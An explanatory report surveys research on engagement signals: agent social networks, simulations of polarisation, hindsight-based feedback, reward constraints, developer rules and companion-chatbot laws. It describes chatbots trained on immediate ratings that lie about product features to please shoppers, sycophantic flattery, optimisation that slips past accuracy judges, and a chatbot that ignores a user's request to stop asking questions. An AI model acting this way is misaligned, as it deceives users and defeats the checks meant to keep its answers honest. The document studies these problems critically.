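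The agent networks described below ran on ordinary models, not on models that researchers had trained on engagement signals. Most of the networks ran on a site where posts compete for likes and replies. Some of the models' developers may have used customers' reactions in training, but none of the studies isolates the effect. In *Moloch's Bargain*, by contrast, El and Zou trained models on the messages that won.

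### Toxic posts on Chirper

Chirper.ai resembles X, except that every user is an agent with a memory and usually a written backstory. Agents choose their own actions from a list that includes posting, liking a post and looking up what is trending. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) analysed 7 million posts that about 32,000 agents wrote between April 2023 and May 2024, when models were much weaker than they are now.

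Hashemi and Macy call an agent toxic if an automatic detector flagged at least one of its posts, which happened to 31% of the agents. They scored each agent's engagement as the average total of likes, views and comments on its posts. Toxic agents scored 0.20 standard deviations higher than the rest. If the scores followed a bell curve, a random toxic agent would outscore a random non-toxic one about 56% of the time. But 80% of the toxic agents got slightly more engagement on their non-toxic posts than on their toxic ones.

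Both results can be true because toxic agents may be popular for reasons other than their toxicity. Suppose non-toxic agents average 10 reactions per post, while a toxic agent averages 12 on its ordinary posts and 11 on its toxic ones. The toxic agent gets more reactions than the others, even though its toxic posts get fewer than its ordinary ones.

An agent counts as toxic if it has written at least one toxic post, which makes this more likely. If every post has a 1% chance of being toxic, an agent with 10 posts has about a 10% chance of being labelled toxic, and an agent with 500 posts has about a 99% chance. Agents labelled toxic therefore tend to be prolific, and prolific agents may also have more followers.

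The remaining 20% of toxic agents got far more engagement on their toxic posts, which could also raise the average for all toxic agents. Hashemi and Macy suggest that these agents could be "super-spreaders" of toxic content. Some may just have been lucky, since an agent with only one toxic post would join the 20% if that post did unusually well. The engagement score also counts views, so a high score may reflect how widely the site displayed a post rather than how much other agents liked it.

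Agents on Chirper show signs of copying each other. Their posts moved away from their backstories over time, and the similarity between agents connected by a follow rose about sixfold in a year. Similarity also rose between connected agents among the 4,805 that had no backstory. Social influence could explain this, but so could a change in the model behind the site, and Hashemi and Macy describe their work as descriptive rather than causal.

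In a small experiment, 500 agents that had posted toxic content were asked whether they would share the same post again. Agents that first had to consider the post's possible harm were 43% less willing to share it. The experiment measured only what the agents said they would do, but it suggests that a line in the prompt can greatly reduce toxic posting.

### What agents posted on Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-style site for agents, opened in late January 2026. According to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), the agents also work elsewhere as personal assistants or coding tools, and can link their accounts to the people who run them. They post, comment and vote in communities called submolts, and the votes add to the author's "karma".

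*The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) covers 232,000 posts and 2.2 million comments collected from Moltbook's first twelve days. Agents introduced themselves, discussed their memory and consciousness, traded tips on getting upvotes, promoted cryptocurrency and founded a religion called Crustafarianism. Some published passwords and access keys. Among posts that received comments, half got their first within about 34 seconds, but agents rarely replied to each other's comments.

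A classifier rated 66.6% of the site's posts as neutral, 19.5% as positive and 13.9% as negative, and a second one found anger to be the main emotion in only 63 posts. Tone varied little between communities. Brach and colleagues attribute the calm tone to the agents' training, which rewards agreeable and cooperative text, and suggest that upvotes then push agents further towards seeking approval. They did not test either part of this explanation.

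### Whether votes rewarded anything

Votes can spread a style only if agents upvote posts that use it. On Moltbook, the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of upvotes, according to a finding cited in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026). But it is hard to tell what those posts had in common. In *Form Without Function* (2026), the correlation between a post's upvotes and its length was 0.063, so length accounted for about 0.4% of the variation. Whether a post included a link accounted for even less.

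Upvotes correlated with the number of comments, at 0.317, perhaps because busy posts were easier to find. The agent with the most karma, about 235,000 points, had written four posts. Of the comments, 97.3% had no upvotes. *Form Without Function* traces this to the routine agents followed when checking the site, which included a step for commenting but none for voting.

Voting was a weak and uneven source of feedback for most agents, but the paper's conclusion that votes carried no signal goes too far. Length and links are crude measures, and agents could have been voting for humour or outrage without affecting either correlation.

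### Whether agents followed the votes

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested whether Moltbook agents wrote more of what had won them votes. They split each agent's posts into consecutive groups, for example of ten, and picked out the top and bottom 30% of each group by votes. They then converted the posts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and calculated

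progress = [d(next, bottom) − d(now, bottom)] − [d(next, top) − d(now, top)]

where d is the distance between the averages of two sets of posts, "now" is the current group and "next" is the one after it. Progress is positive if the agent moves towards its successful posts and away from its unsuccessful ones.

The measured effect of votes on agents' posts averaged about zero. The results were almost the same when the researchers randomly shuffled the votes among the posts, and when they compared word patterns instead of meaning. In a separate test, commenting on a post did not make an agent's later posts more similar to that post.

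In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion after studying a month of activity by 148,000 agents. They compared how closely each agent's posts matched its stated persona before and after its most upvoted post. Of the 9,214 agents with enough data, 71% matched less closely afterwards, and the average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256. Feng and colleagues interpret this as a response to social reward.

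The test by Li, Li and Zhou is more convincing because they shuffled the votes. Feng and colleagues had no comparable control, such as splitting each agent's history at a randomly chosen post, and their data show agents drifting from their personas during their first week anyway. The site also changed abruptly on 9 February, when agents published 356,389 near-identical posts, 96% of that day's total, to create a crypto token. An agent that joined in would have moved away from its persona whether or not anyone had upvoted it.

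The null result also has a limit. If a tenth of the posts received nearly all the votes, most agents' "top" and "bottom" posts may have differed by only a vote or two, giving those agents little to learn from. Agents that received thousands of votes might behave differently, and an average over all agents could hide that difference.

Agents may pick up hostility more directly, from the thread they read before commenting. Feng and colleagues found that 13.7% of comments on hostile posts were hostile, compared with 3.6% of comments on other posts. Some subjects provoke hostility in both posts and comments, so copying may explain only part of the gap. Agents argued less in comments than people on Reddit did, and most hostile comments got no reply.

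### How much people steered the site

People could tell their agents what to post, so a striking post on Moltbook is weak evidence of what agents do unprompted. Feng and colleagues cite *The Moltbook Illusion*, in which Ning Li used the timing of posts to separate human influence from autonomous activity and found that people had started many of the viral episodes. Brach and colleagues cite a finding that activity peaked during North American and European business hours, which suggests that people often triggered the posts. That finding is less conclusive, because an agent running on someone's laptop would also be most active when the laptop was on.

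Brach and colleagues also cite analyses suggesting that a large fraction of the site's 1.5 million reported accounts may share a single network origin. If so, many of the votes may not be independent judgements either.

### Training a model on Moltbook

Brach and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open chat model, on the posts they had collected. As a control, they trained other copies on the same number of Reddit posts. They used three strengths of training and gave each model TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. They also had a language model score the models' answers to separate questions for alignment, from 1 to 100.

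| Training data | Strength of training | TruthfulQA | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.6% | 93.1 |
| Moltbook | Low | 23.1% | 90.6 |
| Moltbook | Medium | 21.2% | 80.0 |
| Moltbook | High | 18.7% | 92.5 |
| Reddit | Low | 20.9% | 92.5 |
| Reddit | Medium | 21.3% | 75.0 |
| Reddit | High | 21.4% | 86.9 |

Human posts from Reddit did about as much damage as agents' posts from Moltbook, so the fall from 36.6% to 18.7% doesn't show that agents' posts are unusually harmful to learn from. The paper describes a consistent decline in alignment, but its table shows a large drop only with medium training, where the margins of error are about 15 points for Moltbook and 17 for Reddit.

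The experiment shows what can happen when a model is trained on social media posts, but it doesn't measure the effect of votes, because Brach and colleagues did not select posts by popularity. To measure that effect, they could train one copy of the model on the most upvoted posts and another on randomly chosen posts of similar length and date.

### Testing one cause at a time

Popular posts on a live site differ from unpopular ones in many ways, but simulations let researchers change one feature and keep the rest the same.

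In *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?*, Peng, Tian and colleagues (2026) built a copy of Weibo, a Chinese site similar to X, with 558 agents running on a small Qwen model. Each agent saw a set of posts with their counts of likes and reshares, and could react or only read. A one-unit rise in the logarithm of a post's count multiplied the odds of a reaction by about 102. In the simplest condition, that raises the chance of a reaction from about 6% to 86%.

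This doesn't prove that the agents followed the crowd. They all ran on the same model, so a post that appealed to one would probably appeal to the others even if they couldn't see the counts. Peng and colleagues let the counts build up naturally, but a cleaner test would show agents the same post with different, randomly chosen counts.

Raising the number of posts an agent saw from about 7 to 33 cut its odds of reacting to any one of them by 73%. Telling agents in the prompt that users typically repost had a bigger effect. Reposts made up under 2% of reactions when the prompt left out what was typical, and 62–83% when it described reposting as the norm. Likes and reposts on a network of agents may therefore reflect the prompt as much as the posts.

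The simulation closest to the feedback loop between votes and visibility is a 2023 study by Törnberg and colleagues, described in *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* (Composta, Fontana and colleagues, 2026). They gave agents American political identities and compared three ways of choosing the posts in a feed. Two feeds that promoted popular posts led to more toxicity and less contact between supporters of different parties. A third, which promoted posts popular with the other side, led to more constructive conversations.

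Recommendations can increase polarisation even without likes. *Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues, October 2026) simulated 100 agents discussing remote work. It measured polarisation as the variance of the agents' opinions, which ranged from −1 to 1. The variance would be 1 if half the agents were at each extreme. The recommender either added new connections between agents or showed each post to four extra agents. It matched agents by how many contacts they shared and, in some runs, also by how similar their opinions were.

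Without recommendations, polarisation ended at 0.64, and the recommenders raised it by 0.05 to 0.12. The increase shrank to between 0.04 and 0.08 when the researchers compared runs with the same number of readings, so part of it came from agents reading more posts. The agents had no memory and never copied each other's style, so these figures measure opinions, not provocative writing.

A smaller test in the same paper did examine provocation. Adding a dismissive sentence to a post reduced opponents' average movement towards its author's view from 0.23 to 0.06. The test did not measure whether the added sentence would have attracted more replies.

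### Polarisation that researchers wrote in

Some of the polarisation in these simulations may come from the agents' instructions. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos, 2026) describes a simulated site like Twitter, with 500 agents based on respondents to an American election survey. A full persona might tell an agent that it is a strong Democrat, voted for Joe Biden, loves scientists and hates Donald Trump. The researchers removed such statements step by step and kept the rest of the site the same.

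With full personas, agents almost never followed anyone from the other party. The researchers removed the lists of loves and hates, the party identity and the vote from the personas, but kept a stated ideology and a list of political concerns. The share of follows that crossed party lines then approached 21.5%, the rate among American state legislators on Twitter. Removing the same statements only from the public biographies that other agents saw made little difference, so the polarisation came mostly from each agent's private instructions.

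With full personas, agents with stronger partisan views also tended to get more reposts, and this link weakened as the researchers removed the partisan statements. Because the researchers had told the agents doing the reposting whom to hate, someone who saw only the full version could wrongly conclude that competition for reposts rewards extremism. Michailidis and colleagues took the lists of loves and hates from earlier simulations, including Törnberg and colleagues' comparison of feeds. That comparison still shows an effect of the feed, since the agents were alike under all three feeds, but the effect might be much smaller with less hostile agents.

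### Rewarding agents for attention

An agent can also pursue engagement because its prompt contains a score. Schneider, Tian and Rizoiu (2025), in *Learning to Make Friends*, had 30 agents running on GPT-4o mini discuss climate change for 15 rounds. After each round, the agents saw their rewards for things such as interacting with others, finding new topics and receiving friendly messages. The reward for self-presentation was

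(1 − β) · (share of actions that are posts) + β · ½ · (1 + tanh(L / 29))

where L is the average number of likes minus dislikes per post, 29 is the number of other agents, and β is the weight on approval. The function tanh keeps the approval term between 0 and 1. That term is 0.5 for a post that everyone ignores and 0.88 for one that everyone likes, so an agent can do fairly well just by posting often.

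Schneider and colleagues compared agents that received tips from a "coach", a language model given a separate prompt, with agents that did not. Rewards generally rose over the rounds in both groups. Coaching sped up early progress on some rewards, but the final levels were broadly similar. Because every agent received rewards, the experiment can't show what the rewards themselves changed, and it did not measure whether posts became less truthful or more hostile. It does show that agents can improve at earning social rewards within a conversation without changes to their weights.

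### The pull towards neutral positions

Other simulations suggest that ordinary models are poor at writing provocative posts. Composta and colleagues simulated Italian Twitter around the 2022 election, with 100 agents over 21 virtual days and ten runs of each version. The agents' posts varied less in tone and toxicity than real users' posts did. Changing the model, the starting network or the feed (ranked by popularity or picked at random) made no significant difference.

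Safety training can't fully explain this blandness, because Composta and colleagues used "uncensored" versions of Llama, which people had modified to discuss controversial topics without refusing. These models may still have kept a mild manner from other parts of their training.

Agents' opinions also often converge. Composta and colleagues cite Chuang and colleagues, whose agents moved towards accurate beliefs unless the researchers gave them a confirmation bias. They also cite Piao and colleagues, whose agents agreed on factual matters such as the shape of the Earth but polarised over politics. Hashemi and Macy found that politically active agents on Chirper scored 0.78 on a measure of polarisation, compared with 0.33–0.42 for human networks, but they left out agents without a clear leaning, which probably raised the score.

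These results conflict less than they seem to, because agents can hold polarised opinions and still write calmly. Moltbook's posts were mostly neutral in tone, yet Li, Li and Zhou found that the topics stayed as varied as before. Behaviour also depends on the personas agents are given. Agents with no strong instructions tend to fall back on the mild manner they learned in training, while agents told to love one party and hate the other act accordingly. It would therefore be a mistake to treat either outcome as the default for agent networks.

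Agents' mild manner limits how far a feed can change them, but that limit is much weaker if training changes the manner itself. Suppose agents rarely copy each other, so that c in the opening formula is 0.2, but the site favours outraged posts three to one. If the model habitually opens with outrage 5% of the time, the share of outraged posts on the site settles at about 8%. If training on the winning posts had raised that habit to 31%, the share would settle at about 38%, and most of the outrage would remain even if the site stopped ranking posts by votes.

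## Changing the signal and limiting its use

Changing how a site ranks posts does little to correct a habit that a model learned in training. To keep such habits from reaching users, a company can collect a better signal, limit what that signal can reward during training, or refuse to release a model that has learned them. Some developers have also published rules against flattery and excessive engagement, and some US states regulate companion chatbots.

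### Asking after the consequences are known

A user who rates an answer straight away has to guess how acting on it will turn out, and the answer itself can make that guess too hopeful. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a remedy in *RLHS* called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which the rater first sees what happened when someone acted on the answer.

Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution and none of the three on sale has it. A suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1, and no purchase 0. If a chatbot falsely says that one of them has 8K and the shopper is 90% sure this is true, they expect the purchase to be worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. An honest answer leads to no purchase, worth 0. A shopper who rates the chat as soon as it ends will therefore rate the lie higher, but the purchase turns out to be worth −1 when the television arrives.

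Let z be the shopper's state of mind after the chat, s the true state of the world, and U(s, z) the value of what the shopper then does. The two kinds of rating estimate different averages:

foresight value = average of U(s, z), with s drawn from the shopper's beliefs

hindsight value = average of U(s, z), with s drawn from a source that has not seen the chat

In both cases, the chat affects what the shopper buys. In the first, it also affects how good the purchase looks, so a model can raise its reward by misleading the shopper.

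Liang and colleagues used a large Llama model to play the shopper and simulate what happened after each decision, because waiting for real outcomes would be slow and letting people come to harm would be unethical. The chatbot could see every product's features, while the shopper had to ask. The researchers trained small Llama models on about 10,000 comparisons, which the simulated shopper made either straight after the chat or after learning the outcome. With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while the value of the decisions fell below zero. In one example, the model trained on immediate feedback claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution, while the model trained with hindsight told the shopper that none did, which was true.

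The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of two trained chatbots.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on whether buyers returned the item | 64% | 23% |

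A company that ran an A/B test and counted only the ratings given straight after the chat would have judged the two chatbots about equally good, although one led people to much worse decisions. Any company that relies on thumbs-up clicks risks the same mistake.

The purchases were imaginary, though, and each depended on a single fact that participants learned right after deciding. Most advice is harder to score. The man who invests in his friend's restaurant may wait a year for the result, and a bad plan sometimes succeeds by luck. Simulating the outcome avoids the wait, but the simulator has to predict accurately how such investments usually turn out. Liang and colleagues point out that even when the simulator is wrong, the chatbot gains nothing by misleading the user, because the chat can't affect the simulator's errors. This removes one incentive to deceive, but a simulator that predicts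 success for most new restaurants would still reward a chatbot for encouraging people to invest in them.

A company could also ask real users some weeks later how the model's advice had worked out. Few would answer, and those who had lost money might already have stopped using it. Even so, a few thousand answers might show whether the replies people liked at the time also helped them.

### Asking someone else

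Another option is to have someone other than the person who wrote the prompt rate the answer. If Shapira and colleagues are right that people reward agreement more when the belief is their own, a stranger's rating should be less biased, but this conjecture is untested.

An independent rater who reads only the chat can still believe the false claim about the television. Liang and colleagues' argument applies to any rater whose expectations depend on the answer, so independent raters also need the product list, the error log or time to look things up. They also know less about what the user wanted. A sensible approach would be to have users judge whether a reply was pleasant and dealt with their question, and have informed raters judge whether it was correct. The developer would then have to combine the two judgements.

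### A limit instead of a weight

When Han and colleagues at Meta trained the company's assistant on heart reactions, they gave each reward a weight and combined them. They ran three training tasks side by side, each with its own prompts. The hearts model scored replies to ordinary users' prompts, while the safety model scored replies to prompts written to provoke harmful answers. The two rewards tended to conflict. Using a small classifier to remove unsafe examples from the hearts data barely helped, so they relied on the safety reward to compensate. Safety violations still rose slightly in both models trained on hearts.

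When a developer adds up weighted scores for each answer, enough engagement can make up for a loss of accuracy. The alternative is a constraint, under which engagement counts only among answers that are already accurate and safe enough. Suppose three replies to the restaurant investor are all safe and have scores from 0 to 1 for accuracy and engagement. The two rules are

weighted score = (1 − w) · accuracy + w · engagement

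constrained score = engagement if accuracy is at least 0.75, and −1 otherwise

With w at 0.5, they give these results:

| Reply | Accuracy | Engagement | Weighted score | Constrained score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls the plan great and praises his loyalty | 0.40 | 0.90 | **0.65** | −1 |
| Is kind, but says six months is optimistic and suggests asking for the accounts | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.625 | **0.45** |
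| Lists the reasons restaurants fail | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.20 |

The weighted rule picks the flattery, and the constrained rule picks the kind correction. A rule based on accuracy alone would pick the list, which he is least likely to want to read.

Lowering w to 0.4 would fix the weighted rule in this case, giving the kind reply 0.66 and the flattery 0.60. But a cleverer flattering reply, with 0.5 for accuracy and 1 for engagement, would then score 0.70 and win. That reply would fail the constraint however engaging it was.

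The accuracy constraint has to apply to every answer. If a developer required only an average accuracy of 0.75, a model could score 0.9 with 98% of users and 0.1 with the other 2%, and still pass with an average of 0.88.

The outcome then depends on the judge that measures accuracy. Suppose the judge wrongly passes 5% of flattering replies, its errors are independent, and any flattering reply that passes is more engaging than every honest one. A system that picks the most engaging approved reply from four candidates, two of them flattering, will pick a flattering one about 10% of the time. With 100 candidates, 50 of them flattering, it will do so 92% of the time. Strong optimisation pressure can therefore defeat a judge that seems reliable when it checks one reply at a time. The judges that Williams and colleagues used as filters missed a lot even without such pressure.

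Training will also favour replies that only just pass the threshold, so the developer should set it at a level where those replies are good enough. A penalty for agreement, a ceiling on win rates and checks on style can each catch some of the problems that the threshold misses.

### Deciding whether to release a model

Some problems appear only after long use. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied 18 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support at least once a week. Most had started with tasks such as schoolwork or planning and drifted towards personal problems, often without noticing. A safety test that opens with a message from someone in crisis would miss this gradual shift.

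A better test would start the old and new models from the same opening and compare them after one, ten and fifty turns. Simulated users make this cheap, but in *PRISM-X* people tended to become friendlier when the chatbot did and simulated users didn't, so a company would also need volunteers.

Tests should also sample susceptible groups directly. Suppose 2% of users are in such a group and the model gives them a harmful reply in one conversation out of ten. A company that reads 1,000 randomly chosen conversations has about a 14% chance of finding no harm. If it reads 100 conversations from the group, that chance falls to about 1 in 38,000. Choosing the group is difficult, since a model can learn to target people by something as irrelevant as their favourite colour. The company could split its results by many user details and examine the groups whose approval rose most.

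None of this helps if a company can set a warning aside, as OpenAI did with the flattering GPT-4o update. To prevent this, a company could decide, before it sees the A/B test results, which findings would stop a launch. It could also give the final decision to someone it doesn't evaluate by daily use.

An engagement test can block an improvement. Han and colleagues suggest using their hearts model to prevent the release of any version that would earn fewer hearts. They add that the company should combine it with checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety, because on its own it mainly rewards a positive tone. But if a company requires a new model to pass every check, it could reject a model that flatters less just because that model would earn fewer hearts. It would be safer to treat a fall in hearts as a reason to investigate.

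### What developers say they aim for

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which sets rules for its models, OpenAI (2025) tells them not to flatter users or agree with them all the time. The facts in an answer shouldn't depend on how the user phrases the question, and a user who asks for criticism should get constructive feedback instead of mere praise. This rule is a default, so a user or a developer building on OpenAI's models can override it with an explicit instruction. Another rule, which nobody outside OpenAI can override, forbids models from treating revenue or selling upgrades as a goal of their own. In OpenAI's example, if a user who is short of money asks about paying for ChatGPT, the model should explain that the free plan may be enough.

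OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes this second rule as a commitment about training too. The company intends to optimise answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". How much this rules out depends on what counts as "non-beneficial", and a company can easily regard a return visit as proof of benefit.

In a post quoted by Tom's Guide's *OpenAI says they are no longer optimizing ChatGPT to keep you chatting*, OpenAI also wrote that it is not trying to maximise the time people spend with ChatGPT. That is compatible with training on thumbs-up clicks and with its later internal goal of raising the number of daily users by 5%, since people can visit more often and stay for less time.

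Anthropic's rule is more specific about dependence. Askell and Carlsmith write in *Claude's Constitution* that Claude should not be sycophantic or encourage excessive engagement or reliance when this isn't in the person's genuine interest. It should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, whom people return to because the friend adds something to their lives. The test for reliance is whether the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may be happy never to learn how to write it. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should also show that it cares about their having other support.

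Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but not which signals are in the reward. OpenAI says it deliberately leaves training recipes out of the Spec. Outsiders therefore can't use either document to check whether clicks influence training.

Both companies also admit that their models fall short. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 short conversations covering 225 points in the Spec. GPT-4o complied in 72% of them, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. The improvement over GPT-4o is probably real, but GPT-5 Thinking also judged the responses, which may have raised its own score. OpenAI had also changed the Spec since training the older models. The published summary gives no separate figure for sycophancy, and Guo and Wolfe still planned to add longer conversations, where flattery can build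 up.

Anthropic measured sycophancy with a classifier that checked whether Claude pushed back, held its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly (quoted in Willison, 2026). Claude did much worse in conversations about relationships than in personal guidance as a whole. Relationships were among the four largest categories when Anthropic sorted 37,657 guidance conversations by topic, so the problem affects many people. Claude's behaviour therefore falls short of Anthropic's stated aim on a subject where flattery can do damage.

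### Laws on companion chatbots

Two early American laws on companion chatbots deal mainly with notices and emergencies. Since 5 November 2025, New York has required operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to crisis services. Operators must also tell users that they aren't talking to a human, both at the start of an interaction (required only once a day) and at least every three hours while it continues.

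California's Senate Bill 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires a similar procedure for suicide and self-harm. Operators must disclose that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. When they know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user to take a break at least every three hours and use reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

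Neither law restricts training on engagement signals. An earlier draft of the California bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent their chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging more use, but legislators removed that provision. The three-hour reminder is a weak substitute. Sessions in the diaries that Vecchione and colleagues collected lasted from fifteen minutes to four hours, so many would have ended before the first reminder.

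Courts have begun to consider the design of these products. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed Megan Garcia to proceed with product-liability claims against Character Technologies, whose companion app her son had used before his suicide. The claims could cover defects in the app, but not the ideas its characters expressed. The judge did not rule on whether designing an app for engagement makes it defective.

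### Whether to use engagement signals at all

The best argument for these signals is that somebody has to decide what a good answer is, and users have a stronger claim to do so than annotators. Wanting a funny or affectionate chatbot is not a mistake that a company needs to correct.

Ignoring users also has drawbacks. Askell and Carlsmith warn against needless refusals, lectures and condescension, and treat excessive caution as a risk. A company that trained only on its own idea of what was good for people could easily produce a model with all of these faults, and user reactions are one of the few ways it would find out about them.

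The participants in Vecchione and colleagues' study show what such a company might take away. One had stopped therapy because of the cost, and another couldn't afford $200 a session or even a reduced rate. Others wanted to talk late at night, or had already complained to their friends too often. For most, the chatbot filled gaps in their existing support rather than replacing it. When OpenAI changed GPT-4o, one man who had spent months building a romantic companion felt that the company had "lobotomized" her. Making a chatbot less affectionate can hurt people who already depend on it, even if they would have been better off never becoming so attached.

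The main counterargument is that users can't easily see how the signal affects replies. They see only the reply they received, so they can't compare it with one from a differently trained model. They also don't know whether a reply ends with a question because they need it or because similar questions kept other people talking. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, people were about equally satisfied with the two chatbots until they learned the outcome.

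Users who notice the problem can't always solve it. Several participants in Vecchione and colleagues' study thought the closing questions were there to keep them engaged, and one told the chatbot to stop asking, but it replied again. Others wrote instructions against flattery but had to keep correcting the chatbot. Many recognised the risks and carried on because they had no better source of support, so their return visits were poor evidence that they approved of how the chatbot treated them.

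The study can't show that engagement training caused any of this. Vecchione and colleagues argue that commercial incentives shape these chatbots, but they had no access to the companies' training data. They also recruited only people who already used chatbots for support, so they missed anyone who had tried this and stopped.

Under OpenAI's rules, its models may infer from context what tone or style a user wants, but should depart from truthfulness and objectivity only when the user explicitly asks. A reasonable compromise would be for a company to treat engagement signals the same way, letting hearts influence how warm or playful a reply is but not whether the model agrees with the user. A heart doesn't show whether the user liked the warmth or the agreement, so the company would still need a constraint on accuracy.

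Emotional support is the hardest case because there may be no fact to check. A kind and accurate reply can still draw someone into another hour of going over the same argument. One of Vecchione and colleagues' participants came to feel that the chatbot had encouraged their overthinking and that they could have moved on much faster without it. A heart reaction that night would have shown only that the reply was comforting. To find out whether the chatbot had helped, a company would have to ask again weeks later.
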